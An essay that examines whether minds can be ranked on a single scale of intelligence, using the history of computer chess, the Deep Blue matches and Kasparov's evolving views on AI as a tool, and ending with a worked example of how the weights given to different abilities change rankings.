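# Is intelligence a single scale? Chess, Kasparov and whether machines remain tools

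## Why was chess taken as a test of intelligence?

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM developed to play Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov won their first match in 1996 and lost the second, in New York in May 1997. No computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match before, and many people thought the result mattered beyond chess. They assumed that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent, a view that may be called the linear model of intelligence. On this view, a machine had just passed the best humans on the scale and would continue to rise.

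Two replies grew out of the arguments over chess. One is that intelligence has too many sides to rank on a single scale. The other, which Kasparov came to defend, is that although machines outplay people, even an unbeatable machine is still a tool in human hands. Knowing why people expected chess to measure intelligence helps in judging either reply.

People associated chess with intellect long before computers could play it. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes a tradition in which the game seemed to demand both patient study and imagination, so people took skill at it as a strong sign of general intelligence. Showmen profited from this belief. For 84 years from 1770, audiences watched the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton with a human player hidden inside, beat opponents who included Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. The first machine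 that really played chess, which the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, could play only one kind of ending, king and rook against a lone king.

The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) also inherited a Western philosophical tradition that, according to an article from the Computer History Museum, goes back to Aristotle and prizes logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence. Someone with those priorities is more likely to look for intelligence in chess than in football.

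The mathematician Claude Shannon had more practical reasons for choosing chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped that it would help solve other problems, including translation, routing telephone calls, logical deduction and orchestrating a melody. Chess suited this purpose because its rules and goal are exact, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Another reason was that most people believed playing chess well requires thinking. Shannon thought a program that played well would therefore force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow their concept of thinking.

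Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early chess program at the RAND Corporation. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes it as the first that aimed to imitate the play of human grandmasters. Ensmenger quotes Simon's reasoning that chess was the intellectual game par excellence, so anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A mailing-list post titled *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the two men's 1958 forecast that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer took thirty-nine years to beat the champion, and it was not offered the title.

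In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he spent on chess, called the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in many of their experiments. Ensmenger takes the comparison more seriously than most of the people who repeated it. Chess suited the routines of computer science as fruit flies suit those of a laboratory, because players had long since worked out a notation, kept records of thousands of games and organised tournaments. Chess also had numerical ratings of playing strength, which put people and programs on one list. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, later of the Deep Blue team, published an article with two colleagues that included a graph of their machines' progress, and many readers took it as a forecast of 3,200 by 1992. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots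 Its Next Move*, a 1996 interview, Horgan reports Campbell's protest that the graph only showed what would happen if present trends continued. Researchers who track their progress on such a graph can easily come to think of intelligence itself as rising along a single scale.

The best-known guess about where the improvement of chess programs would lead came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone, and speculates that there will not. A program may one day defeat every human player, he writes, but chess will then be only one of the things it can do. He expects such machines to be "programs of general intelligence", with moods like those of people, and one of them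 might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry. People sometimes misremember the passage as a claim that no machine would ever beat the best human players.

Simon was optimistic about building such a machine, while Hofstadter doubted that narrow methods could produce one. But both assumed that anything able to play chess at the highest level would need the general mental abilities of a human champion, an assumption that Deep Blue later tested.

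### How Deep Blue chose a move

The method goes back to Shannon's paper. A machine could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards from the results, but there are far too many to check. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves gives about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

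A chess program looks only a certain number of moves ahead, then estimates who stands better. It does this with a scoring function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with small corrections for features such as weak pawns and the number of moves available. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive number favours White.

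The program then works backwards through the tree of moves, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Suppose that White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. If the lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, White should play the first move, because it guarantees at least +1. This procedure is called minimax, and a program can repeat it for as many levels as time allows. A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning avoids much of this work. If the program has already found a move worth +1, and a second move allows a reply worth −7, it can skip the other replies to the second move, because White will not play that move.

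Where a chess program stops searching matters. If the search ends just after White takes Black's queen, the score shows White a queen ahead, even though Black may be about to take White's queen in return. Programs therefore search captures and checks more deeply than quiet moves. They can still miss a disaster one move past the end of the search, which programmers call the horizon effect.

Shannon expected little of a program that examined everything to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side, it would have to score about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes per move at one position per microsecond. Human masters examine far fewer positions. In an experiment Shannon cites, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had a master think aloud about a position, and the master considered 44 positions in all. Shannon preferred a selective program that would follow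 only the promising lines.

Faster hardware removed the objection. In 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, compared with about two for Kasparov, according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001). At that rate Shannon's billion positions take five seconds. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that the 1996 machine looked at all possible moves to a depth of twelve (six by each side) and followed some lines further. Very little in this procedure resembles a grandmaster's judgement. Ensmenger notes that the scoring function is the only part of a minimax program that requires much knowledge of chess. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that the techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably".

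### The matches and what people made of them

Both matches consisted of six games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a game under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine for the rematch. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three, which left the score level before the last game on 11 May 1997. He resigned that game after 19 moves and little more than an hour, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

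A one-game margin over six games is weak evidence of which player was stronger, and Hsu said after the first match that chance always plays a part. Later programs settled that question, and one running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. But the argument in 1997 was about what a machine's victory meant.

One interpretation of the result followed the linear model of intelligence. *Newsweek* had billed the match as "the brain's last stand", and some spectators booed the winner. They treated the result as doomsday for human intelligence as well as for the game, according to *Man: 0 Machine: 1*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. Their reaction was understandable. If chess is the highest test of intellect, as Simon and many others had said, then whatever plays it best is more intelligent than everyone else. Progress had also been steady, since a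 minimax program plays better on a faster computer, and nothing suggested that computers would stop getting faster once they matched Kasparov.

On the other reading, the match had shown that playing chess does not require general intelligence. Davis had already drawn this conclusion between the two matches, when Deep Blue could beat almost anyone. The program was built on "the narrowest possible principles" and could not learn or abstract. It could only produce a next move of extraordinary quality. It could not define checkmate, or even work out whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, which a child who has learned the moves can do.

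The builders of Deep Blue largely agreed. Tan told Horgan that the chess project was "not AI", and Campbell did not think playing chess had any bearing on whether computers can think. Hofstadter, whose guess had been wrong, later said in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" In his view, nobody had learned from its victory how Kasparov sees a chessboard. Ensmenger extends the criticism to the whole field, arguing that chess drew researchers towards fast searching and away from methods with wider uses, and so "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

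For Deep Blue, the second reading is plainly the better one. The machine is a counterexample to the premise that Simon and Hofstadter shared, unless one credits it with general intelligence, which its own makers did not. This shows only that chess is a poor measure of general intelligence in machines, and a better measure might still exist.

Davis also saw a human advantage in Kasparov's 1996 win, which he attributed to Kasparov's ability to step outside the game, see where the program was weak and exploit it. Hofstadter's book had been about this ability to move to a higher level. Tan's account supports Davis's point, since he told Horgan that Kasparov had changed his style of play after losing the first game. Kasparov still lost fifteen months later. Davis had allowed for such a loss, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would keep creative and adaptive capacities far beyond those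 of one who cannot, whatever the result at chess. He may well be right about Deep Blue, but his argument no longer rests on chess.

People sympathetic to the machines often object to such replies because, they say, whenever a machine passes a test, critics announce that the test never measured intelligence. Shannon foresaw this when he wrote that people might narrow their concept of thinking. Tan described the same habit among researchers, who call a problem AI until they understand it and mere computation afterwards. If that is the rule, no machine whose workings people understand can qualify as intelligent.

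The complaint is fair against anyone who treated chess as proof of intellect the day before the last game and as arithmetic the day after. It has less force against Davis, whose reasons did not depend on who won. Any test of intelligence relies on an inference. An examiner who sees a person play brilliant chess presumes that the person can also learn, explain and plan in other matters, because people can only get good at chess by human means. This inference may not hold for a machine that finds its moves in another way. It could be checked in Deep Blue's case, and the elementary questions about bishops and checkmate showed that it did not hold. Critics who drop a test after such a check have learned something about the test. But they should say beforehand what performance would change their minds. Hofstadter did so in 1979, which is why it is possible to say that he was wrong.

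People also disputed who had beaten Kasparov. Hsu later wrote a book about the project, and Times Higher Education's review of it, *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail*, called the match a victory of one skilled team of people over another, only one of which used a computer during play. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Hsu took a similar view, that people had assembled a powerful tool and the tool had advanced. Tan had said much the same in 1996, when he described the contest as "one person using a brain versus many people using a tool". The fifth game of that year's match fits his description. Kasparov offered a draw at move 23, and because the program had no way of accepting one, the IBM team had to decide. They refused, and the program lost the game.

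The team had set the goal and built the machine, but they did not choose its moves and could not have played at its level. Campbell said that it was hard to explain the machine's first win, because a move came from a search through some 20 billion possibilities. Hoane admitted that any cheap commercial program could thrash him. Hsu himself objected in the same interview that Deep Blue was not "just a simple tool like the steam engine".

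### Orders, tools and agents

A *total order* is a ranking in which any two items can be compared. On the chess rating list, for example, any two players are either level or one is above the other. A *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked because each member of the pair is better at something. If players are judged separately on openings and endgames, one player *dominates* another by being at least as good at both and better at one. If one is stronger in the opening and the other in the endgame, neither ranks above the other. The same was true of Kasparov and the Deep Blue of 1997 once tasks besides chess were counted, since Deep Blue won the match but only Kasparov could give an interview about it. The linear model needs something close to a total order of minds, and a victory at chess compares them on only one task.

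A *narrow system* performs well only on a small, fixed range of tasks. Torres y Quevedo's machine, which played only one chess ending, is an extreme case. Deep Blue could play any chess position, but it was still narrow because it could not play checkers.

A *tool* produces an output when somebody uses it, but a person chooses the goal and takes the action. A player who asks a chess program for the best move in a past game, and then decides what to make of the answer, is using a tool. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. A chess program told to raise its rating would be an agent if it then entered online tournaments, picked its opponents and played the games itself. Deep Blue fits neither definition exactly. Within a game it chose each move with checkmate as the goal, but people decided when it played, whom it played and whether to take a draw.

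The quarrel over the 1997 match involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, which depends on how abilities relate to each other across many tasks. The second is whether a superior machine is still a tool, which depends on who picks the goal and who acts. Answering one doesn't settle the other. Somebody could rank all minds on a single scale, place a machine at the top and still regard it as a tool, just as a crane is a tool because its driver controls it, even though it can lift more than the driver can. And even if no such scale exists, people might still have to deal with a machine that is worse than they are at many things but acts without waiting for them.

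## What does Kasparov claim, and how has his view changed?

Kasparov has been explaining his matches against Deep Blue for thirty years. He thinks that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, which makes it hard to place them on a single scale, and that even the strongest machine is a tool. His reasons are less clear. Some are claims about what machines can do, some depend on what words such as "evil" mean, and some are advice to governments. His opinion of the machines has also changed considerably since 1996.

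### From "a new kind of intelligence" to an alarm clock

In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, his Time essay that year, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". It broke up his pawns and opened the board, but he could see no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, and he believed computers could not judge such long-term advantages. He wrote that he could feel, and even smell, a new kind of intelligence across the table.

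Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated all the way to the recovery of the pawn, six moves on, so it had not sacrificed anything. He wondered whether a move he would have made himself is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons. He had no time to answer this during the match, but what he had learned reassured him. Since the machine calculated towards concrete gains, he tried to offer it none, and it played aimlessly. He also altered the move order of a well-known opening, so that the program could not match the position to its database and found no good plan. He concluded that he had seen signs of intelligence, but of a weird and inflexible kind, and that he probably had a few years left before machines overtook him.

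In the 1997 rematch, fifteen months later, a humanlike move unsettled Kasparov again. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a philosopher's essay about his later views, he at first thought that the IBM team had cheated. In the second game he resigned a position that he could have drawn. O'Neill, who interviewed him in 2017, judges that he never recovered during the match and that he took twenty years to get over the defeat. The humanlike move in 1996 had made him suspect a new intelligence in the machine, whereas the one in 1997 made him suspect a person behind it. Both times he assumed that calculation alone could not produce such a move, even though he had found out later in 1996 that it could.

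By 2010 his opinion of Deep Blue had fallen. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) wrote that it was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". He now thought the machines' victory had always been a matter of time, though he would still have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch. He rejected the premise, shared by Simon and Hofstadter, that excellence at chess is a sign of general intelligence, "as pleasant as it might be" to a chess champion. He also complained that programmers had given up trying to build a program that thinks or learns like a human, because fast searching won more games.

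Kasparov's main reason for comparing the machine to an alarm clock was already in his Time essay, where he explained that an apparently deep move had come out of a long calculation. The comparison was therefore not mainly a matter of wounded pride, although he did think less of the machine after it beat him.

### Making peace with the machines

Kasparov returned to the matches in his 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes the book's short history of the contest between humans and machines: thousands of years of human dominance, a few decades of weak competition, a few years of struggle, and then machine superiority at chess for the rest of human history. Rough Type's *The master and the machine*, which introduces a review of the book, identifies its central theme as the way human intelligence shifts with health, mood and circumstance. Kasparov lost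 a game because of his mood, a weakness Deep Blue did not have.

The book is nonetheless cheerful. Kasparov tells readers who feel that technology is overtaking them to be more ambitious, and to worry less about what machines can do than about "what they still cannot do", in a passage quoted in the 2017 review *Kasparov Thinks Deeply About His Battle With a Machine*. In *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, also from 2017, he called Deep Blue conclusive proof that machines could surpass people in complex cognitive tasks, but that year he was still comparing it to an alarm clock in remarks that Fudzilla reported.

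Those statements are consistent if a machine can outdo people at mental work without being intelligent, which is usually what he seems to mean. But in Robotics and Automation News' *Range against the machine*, he conceded that AI "is a form of intelligence because it makes decisions", though not a kind that threatens people, who would keep a vast territory based on emotion and instinct. He uses the word "intelligence" inconsistently, so any arguments of his that depend on it need careful reading.

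DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then built programs that taught themselves, including AlphaGo Zero for Go and AlphaZero for chess and other games. The World's *Garry Kasparov and the game of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that AlphaZero began with no knowledge of chess and, after four hours of training, beat Stockfish, until then the top-ranked engine. AlphaZero was partly the learning machine Kasparov had found lacking in 2010, and he liked its style. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he said that it gave up material for aggressive play and resembled him more than it did his old rival Anatoly Karpov. He now called the 1997 match a blessing.

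Kasparov's opinion of machines in general did not improve. Fortune (2018) reports that he responded to AlphaGo Zero by saying that humans had designed the system and set the parameters for its learning. This is true and bears on who is responsible for the program, but it does not show that the program cannot surpass its designers, since Deep Blue had already surpassed its own.

In a Washington Post interview from the middle of 2026, the journalist Damir Marusic asked Kasparov whether recent advances had made him reconsider his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. In the Greek version, Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), he answers that the last six months have increasingly confirmed his view. He says the pioneers of AI were wrong to expect to reproduce human thinking, because progress has come mainly from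 an enormous growth in computing power. He also cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Things people find hard, such as chess, proved fairly easy for machines, while things a toddler does easily, such as walking or recognising a face, proved very hard to automate.

Moravec's paradox is good evidence that a machine can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, and so that a machine's rank depends on the task. It's much weaker evidence that machines will remain unable to do things people find easy. Phones already recognise their owners' faces, and Kasparov wrote a few months later that self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers.

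Kasparov also argues in the interview that nobody knows what intelligence is, including those who predict superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This is a fair warning to anyone who announces a date for it. But if nobody knows what intelligence is, Kasparov cannot be sure that machines lack it, or that they differ from people in kind.

### Four claims that he runs together

In his interviews, Kasparov moves quickly between four claims that each need their own evidence: that machines play without understanding, that they excel only where people have fixed the rules and the goal, that they amplify human purposes, and that people and machines do best together.

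Kasparov's oldest claim is about understanding. If it means only that a machine can play chess well without understanding it, one example is enough to prove it, and Deep Blue, which could not define checkmate, is such an example. Findings about later machines cannot change that. But Kasparov tends to conclude more broadly that machines do not understand what they do, which has to be checked for each new system. A program that explained its moves correctly, and could apply the same reasons in a game it had never played, would be evidence against this wider claim.

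On Kasparov's podcast *Autocracy in America*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus described systems that failed such a check in another way (*The Computer Scientist*, 2025). He said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would correctly answer that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then make illegal moves of that kind in a game. Deep Blue followed the rules but could not state them, so a system can have either ability without the other. Marcus was talking about particular models of 2025, though, and later models may not have this fault.

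Kasparov's 1996 essay raised the question of whether a machine that makes the right move for alien reasons is intelligent. That question is about concepts, and no experiment will settle it. But Kasparov also offered a behavioural test in 1996, when he wrote that computers were "notoriously materialistic" and might act differently if they understood the game. AlphaZero did act differently, giving up material for an attack, yet in 2020 he said that it was not creative and just saw the pattern and the odds. He may be right, but then less materialistic play was not the real standard. He should either say what a machine would have to do to meet that standard, or admit that he is judging how it arrives at a move and that nothing it does would be enough.

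Kasparov's claim about rules and goals depends on what he calls closed systems, in which people have fixed the rules and the measure of success in advance. He told Wired that machines will dominate games and any other world that humans design, but that he does not believe they can transfer knowledge from one open-ended system to another. For this reason he does not believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board. He said that a computer mostly has to start from scratch even when it moves between similar games.

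A system that learned in one open-ended field and then worked well in another without fresh training would refute this claim. The claim described the game programs of 2020 well enough. By September 2025, Kasparov was introducing his podcast by saying that language models do children's homework and perform complex tasks in fields as different as law and art. Whatever the quality of that work, nobody had to build a new model for each subject. Kasparov also did not always think that the human side of a game would protect it from computers. In the 2010 essay, he writes that bluffing and hidden cards seem to make poker safe from them, but that poker programs were already improving against strong players.

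He also says that people set goals and look for ways to reach them, while machines can only do the second. When David Silver, who created AlphaZero, talks of machines setting subgoals, Kasparov replies that this is not the same. He has a point, because a program that decides to attack the king has not decided to play chess. But whether he is right depends largely on what counts as a machine's own goal. If human design or instruction can play no part in it, his claim is true by definition, since people design all machines. The same standard would also disqualify many human goals. Kasparov says in the 2010 essay that he worked hard because his mother had taught him to, and nobody concludes that his ambitions were not his own. A more informative test would be whether a system given only a vague instruction takes up a worthwhile project that nobody had suggested to it.

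Kasparov's best-known line is that humans have a "monopoly on evil". He said it to Wired in 2020 and to Marcus in 2025. In the Washington Post interview, excerpted in English in Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), he added that the machine amplifies good and bad alike. In The Next Move's *Autocracy in America Ep. 9*, he calls AI "an agnostic tool" whose users determine whether it does good or harm.

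Kasparov's argument is partly about the meaning of the word "evil". Evil requires bad intentions, so if machines have no intentions, only people can be evil, whatever the machines do. He also makes the factual claim that the serious danger comes from people who mean harm. The rest of his argument concerns policy. In 2020 he dismissed talk of making AI ethical as nonsense and asked instead for more public control over companies such as Facebook and Google that collect so much data.

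Kasparov's policy depends on his factual claim, and his point about the word doesn't support it. Marcus mostly agreed with Kasparov and thought deliberate malice in machines was unlikely but not impossible. He added, however, that systems with such a poor grasp of the world could do very bad things by accident. People build dams even though floods have no intentions. If a machine did great damage that nobody had wanted, humans would still have a monopoly on evil, but Kasparov's advice to concentrate on bad actors would be inadequate.

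The word "amplifier" also doesn't quite fit what Kasparov saw happen in chess, because an amplifier only makes a signal louder, whereas computers changed what players were trying to do. He wrote in 2010 that players raised on computer analysis had stopped caring whether a move looked right, and that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". He thought this had freed them from dogma. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine* (2010) interprets the same passage more gloomily, and warns of a world that is more efficient and less beautiful because people have come to value what computers value.

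The claim about people and machines together is the plainest of the four, because games can test it. Kasparov arranged the first trial in León, Spain, in 1998. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a computer with a chess program during the games, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The León match showed that computer help can narrow the gap between two players, but it did not test whether a person with a computer beats a computer alone.

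In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong human with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and were skilled at getting them to analyze positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. An engine that played as well alone as with any partner would count against this claim. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, and engines have improved greatly since 2005.

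Kasparov now sees a smaller role for humans working with machines. In 2010 he called human strategy combined with computer tactics "overwhelming". Ten years later he described people as shepherds who nudge a flock of algorithms. He would now rather have an experienced nurse than a top professor read medical scans with a powerful AI system, because the nurse will know to add only a little and the professor will want to challenge the machine. He compares the human contribution to aiming a very powerful rifle, where a shift of a millimetre moves the shot by metres at a distance of a mile. The comparison shows that small human choices can matter a great deal, but not that they help. A millimetre in the wrong direction makes the rifle miss, and he worries that the professor would make that kind of mistake.

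### His reply to warnings of catastrophe

In September 2026 Kasparov argued against people who think AI could end in disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned over the risks. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance that AI will destroy humanity in the near future at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) accepts that there are serious risks but fears that the public is "losing the plot".

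Kasparov argues that AI cannot by itself manufacture the equipment for a biological weapon, just as a bomb recipe on the internet does not supply the ingredients. He adds that police already work with companies to spot suspicious purchases, and could work with AI companies to spot dangerous projects. He is right that a forecast should count these real obstacles, but they hinder an attacker who lacks materials, and AI may still supply missing knowledge. The case is also awkward for the view that machines amplify human purposes. If they do, they amplify a terrorist's too, and the human monopoly on evil becomes a reason to worry about how capable the machines are.

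Kasparov has less patience for predictions of extinction. He writes that they are "light on specifics", that social media reward whoever is loudest, and that well-meaning researchers may feel that only bombastic claims will get attention. The complaint about specifics is reasonable, since a probability of one in ten means little without an explanation of where it comes from. The remarks about attention are weaker, because they explain why a researcher might exaggerate but would apply equally to a researcher who was right.

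Kasparov's argument from rivalry does not depend on whether AI is a tool. He says authoritarian governments will keep developing AI even if free societies stop, so stopping gains nothing, and he criticises a proposed American moratorium on data centres for halting science. In 2020 he similarly warned that a complete restriction in Europe or America would only give China an advantage. This policy argument rests on a prediction about other governments, and it would fail if they were willing to stop too. If AI were likely to escape everyone's control, the fact that a rival was also building it would not make it safer.

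Kasparov expects more from AI in 2026 than he did before. In the 2025 podcast he suggested to Marcus that the gains from simply adding more data had reached a plateau. A year later he writes that AI-assisted treatments will almost certainly give way to cures, points to a personalised cancer vaccine that had passed its final stage of trials, and wants a political leader to argue for AI as Kennedy argued for going to the moon. He was already impatient in 2020, when he answered complaints about the speed of AI by saying that it was too slow.

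### Does losing free people for better things?

Kasparov also responded to defeat with hope. Around the time of *Deep Thinking*, he argued that machines had replaced manual labour and would now take over the more menial parts of thinking, lifting people towards curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. The Cardiff essay calls this the "Kasparov reply". Its author liked the idea in 2017, when philosophy looked safe from machines. By January 2023, ChatGPT, a chatbot less than three months old, could write a discussion of a problem in the theory of knowledge that the author would have marked in the B range, and an AI-generated picture had won an art contest.

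The essay's first objection is that machines can now do more than menial work, so people cannot count on keeping the valuable tasks. Kasparov partly concedes this. In 2018 he told The World that machines were now going after people with college degrees, political influence and Twitter accounts. Yet in 2020 he said that only 4 percent of American jobs require human creativity and called the rest "zombie jobs", which seems to imply that creative work is safe. In his 2026 essay he praises AI for removing repetitive tasks, but he also expects it to open the way to transformative discoveries, which are not menial work. If machines are supposed to free people to pursue their curiosity, he needs to explain why machines will not be better at satisfying it.

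He might borrow the essay's second point, that a task isn't pointless for a person just because a machine can do it. Chess supports this well. When Wired asked Kasparov why people still follow the world champion Magnus Carlsen, he said, "Cars move faster than humans, but so what?" People want to know which human is best. In 2010 he had called the comparison with cars spurious, because cars do not help anyone run faster while computers do affect how well people play chess. He was objecting to the comparison, and never thought human chess would die out. He likes to joke that he was the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine, but he kept playing until he retired in 2005. The example applies to activities that people value doing or watching, but less to medical diagnosis, where a patient wants the right answer and cares much less who gives it.

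Finally, the Cardiff essay holds that as AI improves, people need more skill in delegating, so that what they hand over fits with a good human life. Kasparov says a lot about delegating well, with the amateurs of 2005 and the nurse with the scanner as examples. But he judges them by results, such as who wins or who reads the scan correctly, while the essay is about which tasks people should keep even when a machine would do them better. He comes closest to that question in 2026, when he writes that people can have the benefits of AI without giving up the habits of thought that make them capable citizens of a democracy. This suggests that citizens ought to do some thinking for themselves, even when a machine would get better results.

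## Can all minds be ranked on one line?

Kasparov holds that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, but things that differ in kind can often be ranked on one scale. A farmer can compare a horse and a tractor, for example, by how much each pulls. The linear model has a problem only if minds share no such quantity. Kasparov has not argued this in any detail, though others have.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects a single ranking of minds in an April 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, which also appears on his own site, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He objects to graphs on which intelligence rises from a small animal to a genius and beyond, as if it were loudness in decibels. Such graphs remind him of the old ladder of evolution, which rose from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis, a disk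 with the earliest life at the centre and all living species around the rim. Every species on the rim has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly writes that, likewise, "there is no ladder of intelligence."

Kelly's evidence comes mostly from animals. If intelligence had a single dimension, he argues, it should be possible to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla, but nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Similarly, a calculator is better than people at arithmetic but not at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that a machine which solves problems people cannot solve is different from people rather than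 smarter.

The comparison with evolution is weaker evidence against a single scale of intelligence than it seems. A cheetah and a tortoise are equally evolved, but the cheetah is still faster. The squirrel is better evidence because it remembers where acorns are better than people do, while people are better at other things. But this example refutes the linear model only if there is no sensible way to weigh the squirrel's memory against everything that people do better.

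### The choice of weights

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no way to rank all minds on one line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on the linear model, since a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs an axis on which to measure it.

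They then imagine somebody trying to build the scale, who would have to sort all mental tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. The formula could include a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 on Model X, but somebody else could construct a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Taking human abilities as the standard would settle which model to use, but without a principled reason. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

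The ranking can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose an examiner gives marks out of ten for chess, language and planning. A human gets 6, 7 and 5, and an AI model gets 5, 9 and 4. If chess counts for 60 percent of the total and the other two for 20 percent each, the human wins by 6.0 to 5.6. If language counts for 60 percent and the other two for 20 percent each, the model wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The table adds two contestants, an all-round system and a chess engine.

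| | Chess | Language | Planning | Total, chess at 60% | Total, language at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Model | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| All-round system | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Chess engine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Whether the human or the model ranks higher depends on how much weight language gets. The human scores higher if language counts for less than a third of the total, the model scores higher if it counts for more, and they tie at exactly a third. People who argue about which of the two is more intelligent are arguing about how much language should count, which no fact about either one can settle.

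The all-round system, by contrast, leads the human by three marks at chess, two at language and three at planning. It therefore dominates the human, and its total will be at least two marks higher whatever the weights. The examiner could also mark language out of a hundred, or make the top marks harder to get, without changing who is ahead at each task.

Neither the engine nor the all-round system dominates the other, because the engine is one mark better at chess and very poor at everything else. Strictly speaking, they can't be ranked, just as the human and the model can't. But the engine scores higher overall only if chess counts for more than eight-ninths of the total, and a test weighted that way would mainly measure chess ability.

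Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about some pairs of minds but not others. Equally reasonable scales disagree about how to rank the human and the model. Only an eccentric scale reverses the order of the engine and the all-round system, and no scale reverses the order of the human and the all-round system. The result is a partial order, in which many pairs may still have a clear ranking.

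Some researchers accept that abilities are uneven but still want a single figure for intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which describes the "jagged" profile of current AI systems, compares overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, one number that is useful even though an engine has many parts. But horsepower is a physical quantity that anyone can measure at the shaft, without deciding how much each part should count. To give a mind a single score, somebody has to decide how much each ability should count.

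Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" and report a model's generality instead, starting from its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. Someone still has to choose the distribution, just as the examiner has to choose the weights, but everyone can see the choice. Dhar and colleagues also warn that two systems with the same average can differ greatly, since one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest, and a single scale would hide that difference.

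### Strange intelligence

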